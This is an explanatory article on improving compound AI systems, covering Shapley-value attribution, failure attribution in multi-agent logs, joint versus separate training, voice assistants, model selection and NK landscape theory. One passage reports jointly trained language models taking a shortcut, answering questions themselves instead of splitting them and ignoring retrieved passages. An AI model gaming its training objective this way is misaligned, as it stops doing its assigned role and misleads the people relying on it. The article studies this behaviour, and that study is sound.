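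The result of a swap also depends on which versions of the other components are in place. For example, a question-answering system with an old retriever and an old language model might answer 40% of questions correctly. A new retriever alone might raise this to 45%, a new language model alone to 60%, and both together to 80%. The new retriever would then add 5 points if the team installed it before the new language model and 20 points if they installed it after.

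### Averaging over every combination

The Shapley value settles this by averaging each component's gain over every order in which the team could install the new components. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In the example, the new retriever adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5 points. The new language model adds 20 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its value is 27.5. The two values add up to the whole 40-point improvement.

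For n components, let v(S) be the system's score when the team has installed the new versions of the components in the set S. The Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what component i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With two components, it is always 1/2.

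Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, calculated Shapley values for an agent with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small model, Llama 3 8B, ran all four at first. The team then replaced it with a stronger model in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules. These are the values in percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Module | Proving theorems | Operating a computer by typed commands |
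|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Reasoning | 5.7 | 45.8 |
| Action | 66.0 | 7.1 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Total gain | 79.8 | 59.8 |

A developer who can upgrade only one module should choose the action module for theorem proving and the reasoning module for the computer tasks. The best choice depends partly on the original model. When Yang and colleagues reran their robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the original model, 92% of pairs of models kept the same order when ranked for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, close to the 50% expected by chance.

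Choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each module doesn't always produce the best agent. On shopping tasks, the resulting mixture succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. But on maths problems, the mixture scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5 32B running all four modules scored 86.6%.

A component's effect can also vary widely between combinations, which an average doesn't show. In Liu's maths agent, planning had a Shapley value of −5.7 points, but removing it from the full agent raised the score by 18 points. On questions that required facts from several documents, adding step-by-step reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.215, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Adding it to an agent with tools and self-reflection raised the score from 0.193 to 0.220. These effects may matter less in stronger models. With Claude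 Haiku 4.5, the agent scored about the same on these questions with one component as with all five.

The number of combinations doubles with every component, so a system with 20 components has more than a million combinations to test. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tracing how content passes between language-model agents in a single run, which takes less computation. The result matches the ordinary Shapley value under certain conditions, but a team can't be sure from one run what the agents would have done with different inputs.

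### Which agent made the system fail?

Engineers often have to start from a single failure. When several agents work on a task and the final answer is wrong, the log may contain dozens of messages. Finding the agent and step responsible is called failure attribution, and researchers usually look for the earliest error that caused the failure.

In 2025, researchers released Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the agent and step responsible for the failure. The researchers asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

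Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on runs from the same collection. On short runs, averaging nine steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 66.7% of the time and the right step 50.8% of the time. On long runs, averaging 29 steps, it named the right agent 82.1% of the time and the right step 35.7% of the time. An agent may act many times in a long run, so engineers who know which agent failed can still have many steps to search. The long-run percentages are consistent with a sample of 28 runs, in which one more correct answer would add 3.6 points.

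Some of the apparent errors may come from the answer key. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. An expert who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code.

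Experts agree more when they have to choose a single critical step. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators did this for 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.91 on customer-service-style tasks and 0.67 on longer programming tasks. A debugging tool can therefore reasonably aim to identify one step on some tasks, but on others a short list of likely steps may better reflect the uncertainty.

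Researchers can avoid disagreement by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The faulty step is therefore known, but the inserted errors can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that read each step separately, so it couldn't compare the step with the rest of the run. It still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs on two of the agent systems in the collection. GPT-4.1 found it in only 58.8% of runs on one of those two systems.

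Training on runs with inserted errors can teach a model to detect side effects of the insertion instead of the error itself. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when they added plausible reasoning to the later steps. On another collection, the word-counting classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A team choosing a debugging tool should therefore check its accuracy on natural failures.

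Reading a log can only suggest a cause. To test it, engineers can change the suspected step and rerun the system from there, as *DoVer* (2025) does automatically. But language models don't always give the same output twice, so a rerun may succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) addresses this by comparing one targeted repair with methods that could run the whole task up to three times. The targeted repair fixed nearly three times as many failures as the best of those methods, which is good evidence that it addressed something that contributed to the failures.

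Finding the source of a failure can also help improve the system. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. (2026) trained a small model to trace failures and used its feedback to raise the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. Still, a team deciding which agent to rebuild needs to look at successful runs too, because a change that repairs one failure may break something that works. In the captioning study, correcting the detector slightly lowered the ratings of captions that had been satisfactory.

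### Repairs that need two changes

If engineers change only one component at a time, they can't discover an improvement that requires two changes together. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, using a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined the solvers' results. The researchers corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent, then restored the correct numbers and checked whether the task succeeded. In the eight cases where both numbers had to be restored, testing one repair at a time found no solution, but testing pairs as well found the right repair every time.

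Shapley values take every combination of repairs into account, but they don't show how many repairs are needed. Suppose two messages are wrong and the system succeeds only if both are repaired. The second repair brings success, and each message comes second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If repairing either message is enough, the first repair brings success, and each message again has a value of 1/2. The engineers need to make two repairs in the first case and one in the second, but the Shapley values are the same.

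Testing pairs is practical for small systems, but larger groups can be far more numerous. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Li and colleagues reduced the number of tests by using a map of which messages influenced which others to rule out some pairs. In simulated systems, this cut the average number of runs from 56.3 to 25.3 without missing any repairs of the kinds they were looking for. However, when they hid a tenth of the map's connections, the method found the complete set of repairs in only about 55% of cases. The researchers also supplied the correct messages, which engineers with a real failure would first have to work out.

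In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so testing one component at a time gave a fairly good estimate of the total. But every correction kept the original design, in which the language model doesn't receive the picture, so these tests can't measure how much a different design would help. Nushi and colleagues suggest that designers could also test changes to the design, such as giving the language model the picture.

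## Is it better to train the components together?

Engineers who test one change at a time can miss a fix that requires two changes together. End-to-end training adjusts all the components together to improve the system score, so it can make both changes at once. But it sometimes fails where separate training works, and it can leave components hard to test or replace. Another approach keeps the components separate and trains each one on a target that tracks the system score more closely than the component's usual test does.

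### Passing the error back

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program measures the error in the network's output and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times.

If two components form a chain, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradients for the upstream one. Let w be one of its weights, y its output, z the system's final output and E the system's error. Then

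dE/dw = dE/dz × dz/dy × dy/dw.

Suppose y rises by 2 for each unit of w, z rises by 3 for each unit of y, and E rises by 0.5 for each unit of z. Then E rises by 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 for each unit of w, so training lowers w to reduce E. Each additional component in the chain adds one factor to the product.

Joint training could have repaired the cold store, where the new thermometer was accurate but the controller still subtracted 2 degrees. Let b be the thermometer's error and s the amount the controller subtracts. The system's squared error is (b − s)², which starts at (0 − 2)² = 4. Its gradient is −4 for b and 4 for s, so gradient descent raises b and lowers s at the same rate until both equal 1. The system's error is then zero, without anyone having to find the fault. But training has made an accurate thermometer read 1 degree too high, because the system's error depends only on the difference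 between b and s.

The method needs small changes in a component's output to cause small changes in the system's error, which isn't possible when the output is words. A slight change to a recogniser's weights usually leaves "leads" as "leads", so the gradient is zero, and when the word does become "Leeds", it changes all at once. Engineers therefore make jointly trained components exchange probabilities or vectors instead of words.

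### From separate to joint speech recognisers

Classical speech recognisers combined an acoustic model and a language model that engineers had trained separately. In 2014, Alex Graves and Navdeep Jaitly trained a single network to turn sound directly into letters. The network had a word error rate of 27.3% on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. Adding a separate language model cut this to 8.2%, so the network had learned far less about English from its recordings than a language model could learn from text.

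More data changed the result. In 2018, a Google team reported on a recogniser built around a single network and trained on 12,500 hours of voice searches. Its word error rate on voice search was 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for the company's best conventional recogniser. On dictation, the rates were 4.1% and 5.0%.

Many of today's most accurate recognisers mix the two approaches by starting from a language model that has already learned from text alone.

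### Driving systems built around the plan

Developers of self-driving cars traditionally trained perception, prediction and planning separately, as *ALN-P3* (2025) recounts. UniAD, published in 2023, put all three into one network. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its parts exchange vectors called queries, so training can use the error in the planned path to adjust the parts that detect and track other cars. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because its designers treated detection and prediction as support for planning rather than as goals in themselves. Joint training was expected to let fewer errors build up from one stage to the next.

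Later designers removed some of the intermediate jobs. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a system called UAD that doesn't need people to label objects in three dimensions. On recorded drives, its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. Recordings are weak evidence, and UniAD later did badly in a simulator, but UAD's driving score on long simulated routes was 41 points higher than that of VAD, another jointly trained system. All three systems were trained jointly, so these comparisons don't measure the gain from joint training.

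By 2026, joint training was standard in driving research, but *AutoMoT* (2026) notes that conventional end-to-end systems still struggle with complex and rare scenes. It proposes a model that combines vision, language and driving.

### Chained voice assistants against single speech models

Voice assistants offer a more direct comparison, because companies sell both kinds. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 assistants on 213 simulated customer and staff calls, five times each. A call counted as accurate if the assistant made exactly the right changes to the records, kept to the facts and the company's policies, and spoke names and codes correctly. It passed on experience if the replies were short and well timed and moved the call forward.

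The most accurate chain, which used GPT-5.4 as its language model, was accurate in 50% of calls but passed the experience evaluation in fewer than 1%, mainly because of poor timing. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a single speech model, was accurate in 47% of calls and passed the experience evaluation in 57%. Chains with smaller, faster language models had better timing but were less accurate.

When the simulated callers had French accents, the chains' average task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points, while none of the three single speech models became significantly less accurate. Adding coffee-shop noise increased the chains' drop to 19 points, but the speech models' average stayed within 5 points of its original level. A chain is likely to fail a task once its recogniser gets a name or booking code wrong. Among the seven chains, the share of such details transcribed correctly had a correlation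 of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

Billa found that noise had the opposite effect. With background chatter as loud as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points on a test of whether short film reviews were positive, while a chain using the recogniser Whisper lost only 2.6. The two results may be compatible, because Billa's speech models were older and a misheard word matters less in a film review than in a booking code.

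Speech models can also identify the general request correctly but get a detail wrong. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speech model made this kind of error by replacing "rap" with "rock". The chain kept the right word because its transcript was correct.

The gap in completed tasks between speech models and chains of separate components is smaller in tests with human callers. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), the best speech model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, completed 94.7% of tasks, and a chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5%. The chain beat several speech models even though its language model, GPT-4o Mini, was two years old. Participants tended to prefer faster assistants, and their favourite, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74.6% of tasks. On the harder simulated calls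 in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), Grok Voice, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live ranked in the top three, but even Grok Voice completed only 44.7%.

Speed is the more consistent advantage. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) compared a single speech model with nine chains. The speech model's answers scored only slightly higher than the best chain's (80.0 against 79.1), but it took 238 milliseconds instead of 625. Single models can also handle interruptions themselves. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes how developers using a chain have to write code that detects the interruption, stops the speech and deletes the unspoken words from the conversation history.

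However, a speech model has to reason while keeping up a conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech models on customer-service tasks, and the models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio. GPT-5, which received the tasks as text and had time to reason, completed 85%. In September, *τ-Multilingual* (2026) still found voice systems 17 to 41 points behind text systems, depending on the language. These comparisons are between different models, so speech may not account for the whole gap. But they help explain why OpenAI divided GPT-Live into a voice model and a model for harder reasoning.

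### Failures in joint training

Joint training can fail even when each component is easy to train alone. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, showed this with a tiny network that had to reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through four units. One such network learned the task reliably, but when Glasmachers connected several in a row and trained them together, each extra network multiplied the training time by roughly ten. With five in a row, eight out of ten runs still hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient calculations.

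Glasmachers next took a network that recognised handwritten digits and added networks to the end that only had to copy its answer. The added networks made training much harder.

| Copying networks added | Result of joint training |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 99.3% of digits correct |
| 1 | Nearly 99% correct, after longer training |
| 2 | 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits |
| 3 | 1 of 10 runs did |
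| 4 | Training failed entirely |

The last experiment used two components that depended on each other to learn. A robot on a small grid had to plan five moves in advance. One component predicted the results of moves, and the other used those predictions to choose which moves to make. When Glasmachers trained both together, the robot learned to reach the goal in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Yet the predictor learned well from random moves, and the chooser learned well once it had a trained predictor.

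The chain rule helps explain these failures. The factor dz/dy comes from the downstream component. If that component's weights are still random, the upstream component receives a meaningless direction for its changes and sends meaningless input downstream. On the grid, the predictor couldn't learn about the goal until the robot had been there, and nothing led the chooser to send the robot there until the predictor had learned about it.

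Glasmachers concedes that the examples are somewhat contrived. The copying networks were also unusually hard to train when chained together. The units in their narrow middle layer have a slope of at most 1/4, so in a chain of four networks, these layers multiply the gradient by at most 1/256, before counting the weights. By 2015, engineers had trained networks with more than a hundred layers by adding shortcuts that carry signals past some of them. The experiments therefore show that joint training from random weights can fail, but not how often it fails in well-designed systems.

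Training the components separately before training them together avoids much of the problem, because each then receives useful input and gradients as soon as joint training begins. Glasmachers got the robot's planner to work this way. UniAD's perception parts were also trained for a while before the whole network was.

### When components stop doing their own jobs

Joint training can change what the components do even when it succeeds. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) studied systems of language models trained by reinforcement learning. This method makes every component more likely to repeat choices that lead to correct final answers, so it doesn't need to pass gradients between components.

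In one system, a language model had to split a question into simpler ones for a much smaller model to answer. Training made the final answers more accurate, but the share of simpler questions that already contained the final answer rose from 14% to 60%, which means the first model was often answering the original question itself. When the researchers added a penalty for leaving the assigned role, 86% of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

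In the other system, a reader had to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. The researchers tested it by swapping in passages that implied the opposite answer. For example, if a passage wrongly places Mount Diablo in Nevada, the reader should answer "no" when asked whether it is in the same state as Mount Tamalpais. The reader's answers agreed with the passages 86% of the time before joint training and 54% afterwards, close to the 51% expected from a reader that ignored the passages. A company that updated its documents might therefore keep getting the old answers.

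The penalty works by comparing the model's predictions with and without its role instructions. For each likely next word v, the researchers calculated

u(v) = log P(v with role instructions) − log P(v with neutral instructions)

and subtracted the average over the likely words. They then penalised squared differences between these values and the values before training. This lets a component improve at its task as long as its instructions continue to affect it in the same way. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the penalty blocking useful learning, although the researchers' analysis of the gradients suggests that it mainly blocked the shortcut. The answering model was also deliberately weak, which increased the benefit of giving it the answer.

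### Replacement, diagnosis and data

Jointly trained components are hard to replace because each has adapted to the others, like the thermometer and its controller. In a chained voice assistant, developers can try other components without retraining anything. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) compared two sets of components within the same framework. One set completed 71.0% of calls, while a set made entirely by NVIDIA completed 43.0%. Unreliable hosted services caused part of the difference, but the gap was still 22.7 percentage points among answered calls. A company that found such a gap could switch to the better set.

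Joint training also makes faults harder to locate. Oracle substitution requires someone to write down what a component should have produced, and nobody can do that when the output is a vector of several thousand numbers. Components that pass text to each other can be tested separately. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested only the language model in a chained assistant, but gave it the transcription errors and broken-up messages it would receive on a real call. Six of the seven models were within 6.4 points of one another at choosing the right tool, but their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points. A test of the whole assistant would have mixed these differences with the speech recogniser's errors.

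Finally, joint training needs examples of the whole task. Developers can train an assistant's recogniser and language model separately, using transcribed speech for the recogniser and text for the language model. To train the two together from scratch, developers need recordings of requests paired with good replies. If callers have 30 accents and make 200 kinds of request, there are 6,000 combinations, and the developers may need examples of many of them. Glasmachers suggests that the data required could grow exponentially with the number of components.

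Joint training can sometimes reduce the need for labelled data. In self-driving, for example, a recording of a human driver already contains a reasonable path for the car to follow, so developers who train the whole system to produce such paths can do without some of the labels that separate detection and mapping components would need.

### Giving each component a better target

The chain rule doesn't work for many compound AI systems because their components exchange text, call search engines or run on another company's servers. Engineers can still tune the prompts. DSPy, a widely used software library, tries different instructions and worked examples in the components' prompts and keeps combinations that raise the system's score. TextGrad replaces gradients with written criticism. A language model explains what was wrong with the final answer, and TextGrad turns this into suggested changes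 to earlier prompts.

These methods can require many runs of the whole system. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, reduce the need for such runs by training a local reward for each component, which predicts how much the component's output will help the system. Suppose a system turns a question into a search query, retrieves documents and writes an answer. Optimas trains the query writer's reward as follows:

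1. Run the system as far as the query writer and generate two different queries.
2. Finish the run several times with each query, and average the scores of the final answers.
3. Mark the query with the higher average as the better one.
4. Train a reward model r to score better queries above worse ones.

The training loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

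If both queries receive the same reward, the loss is 0.69. If the better one leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13.

Optimas can then compare many new queries without running the rest of the system. It tunes each component with a suitable method, such as trying new prompts or training a model's weights. It accepts a change only if the system score rises on a small set of test cases. Since the change may affect what the other components should do, Optimas updates their rewards with new comparisons.

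The team tested Optimas on five systems and allowed it and DSPy about the same number of full runs. The scores below use different measures for some tasks, but higher is always better.

| Task | Before tuning | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
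| Answering questions from several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Optimas improved all five systems, while DSPy made two of them worse. Optimas scored on average about 11% higher than the best alternative for each task, a figure calculated from the published results. The gains in product recommendation and code were small, and the untuned recommendation score varied by several points between runs.

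Given two outputs from a component, the local rewards scored the one that led to a better final result higher only 78% of the time. But GPT-4o did no better than chance when the team asked it to judge the outputs from 20 examples. A local reward can also copy a fault in the system score. One question-answering task used a score that penalised extra words, so the reward favoured short answers and the tuned prompt limited their length.

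The team proved that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would raise the system score. One condition is that each component has a single best setting when the others stay fixed. At that point, changing two components together might still raise the score much further.

### Choosing a model for each component

The same problem arises when engineers choose which language model to use in each component. With ten models and six components, there are a million combinations. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMSelector, a method that avoids testing them all. For each training question, it tries every model in one component, keeps the model that does that component's job best, and moves to the next component. After going through all the components for every question, it chooses the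 combination that was best for the most questions.

This needs only 10 × 6 = 60 trials per question, but it is certain to find the best combination only under strong assumptions:

- The ranking of models for a component doesn't depend on the models in the other components.
- A better model in one component never makes another component worse.
- The system never gets worse when a component gets better.
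- Each question has only one best combination.

The researchers say that the assumptions about components don't always hold, and that the method can still be useful when those assumptions fail. Their experiments had ten models available and compared the chosen combinations with the best result from using one model throughout. DSPy tuned prompts for GPT-4o only.

| Task | One model throughout | DSPy | LLMSelector |
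|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 89% | 87% | 95% |
| Writing a paragraph that includes given concepts | 75% | 71% | 84% |
| Answering short factual questions | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Checking claims | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Solving a problem found in a table | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| A second artificial table task | 44% | 0% | 100% |

The two largest gains come from artificial tasks, and the others range from 5 to 9 points. One of the artificial tasks shows why a local target can be more useful than the system score. The system had to find a particular problem in a table and solve it. An example is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11), where a true statement counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right problem but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems correctly but picked the wrong ones from the table. Using Claude to find the problem and Gemini to solve it gave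 perfect results.

A search guided only by the system score got stuck with GPT-4o Mini in both steps, because replacing it in either step alone didn't raise the score. LLMSelector avoided this by using a language model to judge each step separately. The judge could detect that Claude had found the right problem even though the final answer was wrong. This judge may have succeeded where the one in the Optimas tests failed because the correct output of each step was easy to recognise. LLMSelector also gives its judge the correct final answer.

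Researchers have since tried to avoid assuming that better components never hurt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and earlier examples, such as the harness tuned for Qwen, show how it can fail. Their method looks for the cheapest combination of models that meets a quality target, such as 95% of the quality of an expensive reference system. The savings can be large. They estimate that filling the gaps in a million-row table with GPT-5.2 in every component would cost about $180,000.

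SCOPE keeps upper and lower estimates of each combination's cost and quality. It picks the combination that could be cheapest among those that might still meet the quality target, and tests it one question at a time. It stops the test early if the estimates show that the combination's quality is too low or its cost too high. SCOPE is likely to meet the quality target even if upgrading one component harms another. On three data-processing tasks, its final choices cost as little as a sixth as much as those found by the best competing method. On new data, they cost 2% to 5% as much as the reference system, with competitive quality.

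*DAGGER* (2026) describes a way to estimate how well a combination of models will perform without running it. The method uses each model's accuracy and a measure of how the results of connected components depend on each other. Measuring every pair would be impractical, so the method measures some pairs and infers the rest from patterns in those measurements.

Tuning prompts one at a time carries a similar risk. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) examined a retail assistant with four components. The one that chose tools caused the most failures, but correcting its prompt made the results worse. Correcting the first component, which rewrote the customer's request, improved the results. The paper attributes this to the components having adapted to one another's wording.

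### When each approach works best

Joint training has the clearest advantage when an interface removes information the system needs, such as a caller's tone of voice. Developers also need control of all the components and enough data on the whole task, as Google had with its 12,500 hours of voice searches.

If the components already work well and the interface carries the right information, joint training may add little. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) trained a document retriever and an answer writer separately, together and in two phases. All three approaches improved the answers by about the same amount, but they needed significantly different amounts of computation. Which approach needed the least depended partly on whether the training data labeled the right documents for each question.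 Engineers need those labels to train the retriever alone.

Local targets suit systems whose components exchange text or belong to different companies, but they still require some runs of the whole system. Optimas used the equivalent of about 700 full runs on average, which may be too many if each run is slow or needs a person to judge the result.

Sometimes engineers can improve the interface without training anything. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared single language-model calls with chains in which later stages received only the previous stage's output. The chains scored up to 40.5 percentage points lower on mathematics problems. Where the loss was more than 5 points, also giving a later stage the original problem recovered a median of 63% of the loss. Adding a similar amount of unrelated text recovered nothing, so the later stages had been missing information from the problem. Changing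 an earlier stage's instructions also helped. Telling a stage that listed the facts in a problem to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss for all nine models tested.

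## How does dependence between components affect the pace of improvement?

If engineers test each change on the whole system and keep only those that raise its score, the system never gets worse, but it may stop improving long before it reaches the best available design. How soon it stops depends on how interdependent its components are. Most of the theory on this comes from biology, economics and management research, which treat improvement as a search through possible designs.

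### A trap with two components

Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and engineers have an old and a new version of each. These are the system's scores:

| | Old B | New B |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 5 | 4 |
| New A | 3 | 9 |

The engineers start with both old versions, which together score 5. They try the new A, but the score falls to 3, so they restore the old A. They then try the new B, but the score falls to 4, so they restore the old B. They stop at 5, although a design that scores 9 is available. Researchers call their design a local optimum because no single change improves it.

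This can't happen if the components are independent. If the new A always added 1 point and the new B always added 3, the engineers would reach 9 in either order.

Engineers can escape the trap by testing both changes together, or by keeping a harmful change until they have tried the next one. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of components, and if they keep a harmful change, they usually don't know which later change, if any, will make up for it.

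If someone filled in the four scores at random, about one table in three would contain a second local optimum. The best design is always a local optimum, and the design in the opposite corner is also one if it scores higher than the remaining two, which happens one time in three.

### The NK model

In the 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues studied such traps in larger systems. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, treated evolution as an uphill walk in which each step is a single change that makes an organism or molecule fitter. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, described a model of how interactions between parts affect this walk. N is the number of parts, and K is the number of other parts that affect each part's contribution to fitness.

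In the simplest version, each part has two possible states. Its contribution depends on its own state and the states of K others, so there are 2^(K+1) combinations for each part. The model assigns each combination a random contribution between 0 and 1, and the design's score is the average of the N parts' contributions.

If K is 0, each part has a better state whatever states the other parts are in. There is only one local optimum, and engineers can find it by testing each part once.

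When K is larger, changing a part replaces its own contribution and, on average, those of K other parts with new random numbers. Suppose a system has 20 parts that each contribute 0.7. The new numbers average 0.5, so a change that replaces many of them is unlikely to raise the score:

| K | Contributions replaced by one change | Chance that a given change helps | Chance that none of the 20 changes helps |
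|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 6% | about 28% |
| 19 | 20 | under 0.1% | about 98% |

The last column treats the 20 changes as independent, which is only roughly true.

At K = 19, every change replaces all the contributions, so a design's score reveals nothing about the scores of similar designs. A design is a local optimum if it beats the 20 designs that differ from it by one change, and the chance of that is 1 in 21. The expected number of local optima is therefore 2^20/21, or about 50,000. For N parts that all affect one another, it is

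2^N / (N + 1).

The walks also get shorter as the parts become more dependent. A walk from a random starting design takes ten steps on average when the 20 parts are independent and about four when they all interact.

These results follow from the model's assumptions. Whether they apply to a particular machine depends on whether its interactions resemble random numbers, and in many machines they don't. A stronger engine improves most cars, even if some also need new brakes. Kauffman and Weinberger were modeling antibodies, and set K at about 40 because that gave walks of six to eight steps, the number observed as an antibody matures. With that value, several of the model's other predictions broadly agreed with experiments. This agreement supports using the model for antibodies, but is little help in choosing K for anything else.

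The pattern of interactions matters as well as their number. Buzas and Dinitz (2014), in *An analysis of NK landscapes*, found that among systems with the same N and K, those with a greater variety of interactions tended to have fewer local optima. They also showed that when K is much smaller than N, a part's own average effect tends to be larger than its interactions with other parts. Changing one part at a time can then improve the system a lot before it reaches a local optimum.

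A system with many local optima can still be easy to improve. Suppose 20 parts, each with two possible versions, form four separate groups of five, and each part depends on all the others in its group. Each group has 2^5/6 ≈ 5.3 local optima on average, so the whole system has about 5.3^4 ≈ 800. But engineers can test all 32 versions of each group separately and find the best of about a million designs in 128 tests. This is an extreme case of Simon's near decomposability, with no interactions between groups.

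### Simon's watchmakers

Simon also used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such groups matter. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

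Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million by Simon's figures. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Simon compared their work in three steps:

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one.
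2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
3. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Tempus therefore takes about 20 × 20,000 / 111 = 3,600 times as long, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

The true figure is about half that. A course page from MIT credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong. The second step compares only interrupted attempts, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten parts' worth of work. If p is the chance of an interruption, the expected number of parts a watchmaker has to add to complete an assembly of n parts is

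((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

This gives about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch. For Hora, it gives 10.6 for each assembly, or about 1,170 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If nobody calls, Tempus is faster, because he makes 1,000 additions and Hora makes 1,110.

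The story assumes that a watch can be built from stable subassemblies without being any worse, and that both men already know how to build it. Simon applied it to evolution, where neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. He called the assumptions unrealistic and warned against taking the number seriously, although he thought they probably understated the advantage of subassemblies. He was more confident that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

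In a search for better designs, a stable intermediate form is a partial improvement worth keeping on its own. The two-component system has none, because replacing either component alone makes it worse. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which circuits of logic gates evolved towards several design goals. The more complex circuits could evolve only after circuits of intermediate complexity had appeared. The problem engineers face is closer to this simulation than to the watchmakers' task, because engineers also have to discover their designs.

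### A formula for the rate of improvement

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues derived a formula that links the number of interacting components to how fast a technology's cost falls. They simplified an earlier production model that Auerswald and colleagues had studied using simulations.

In the new model, a technology has n components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. Changing one component affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at innovation works as follows:

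1. Pick a component at random.
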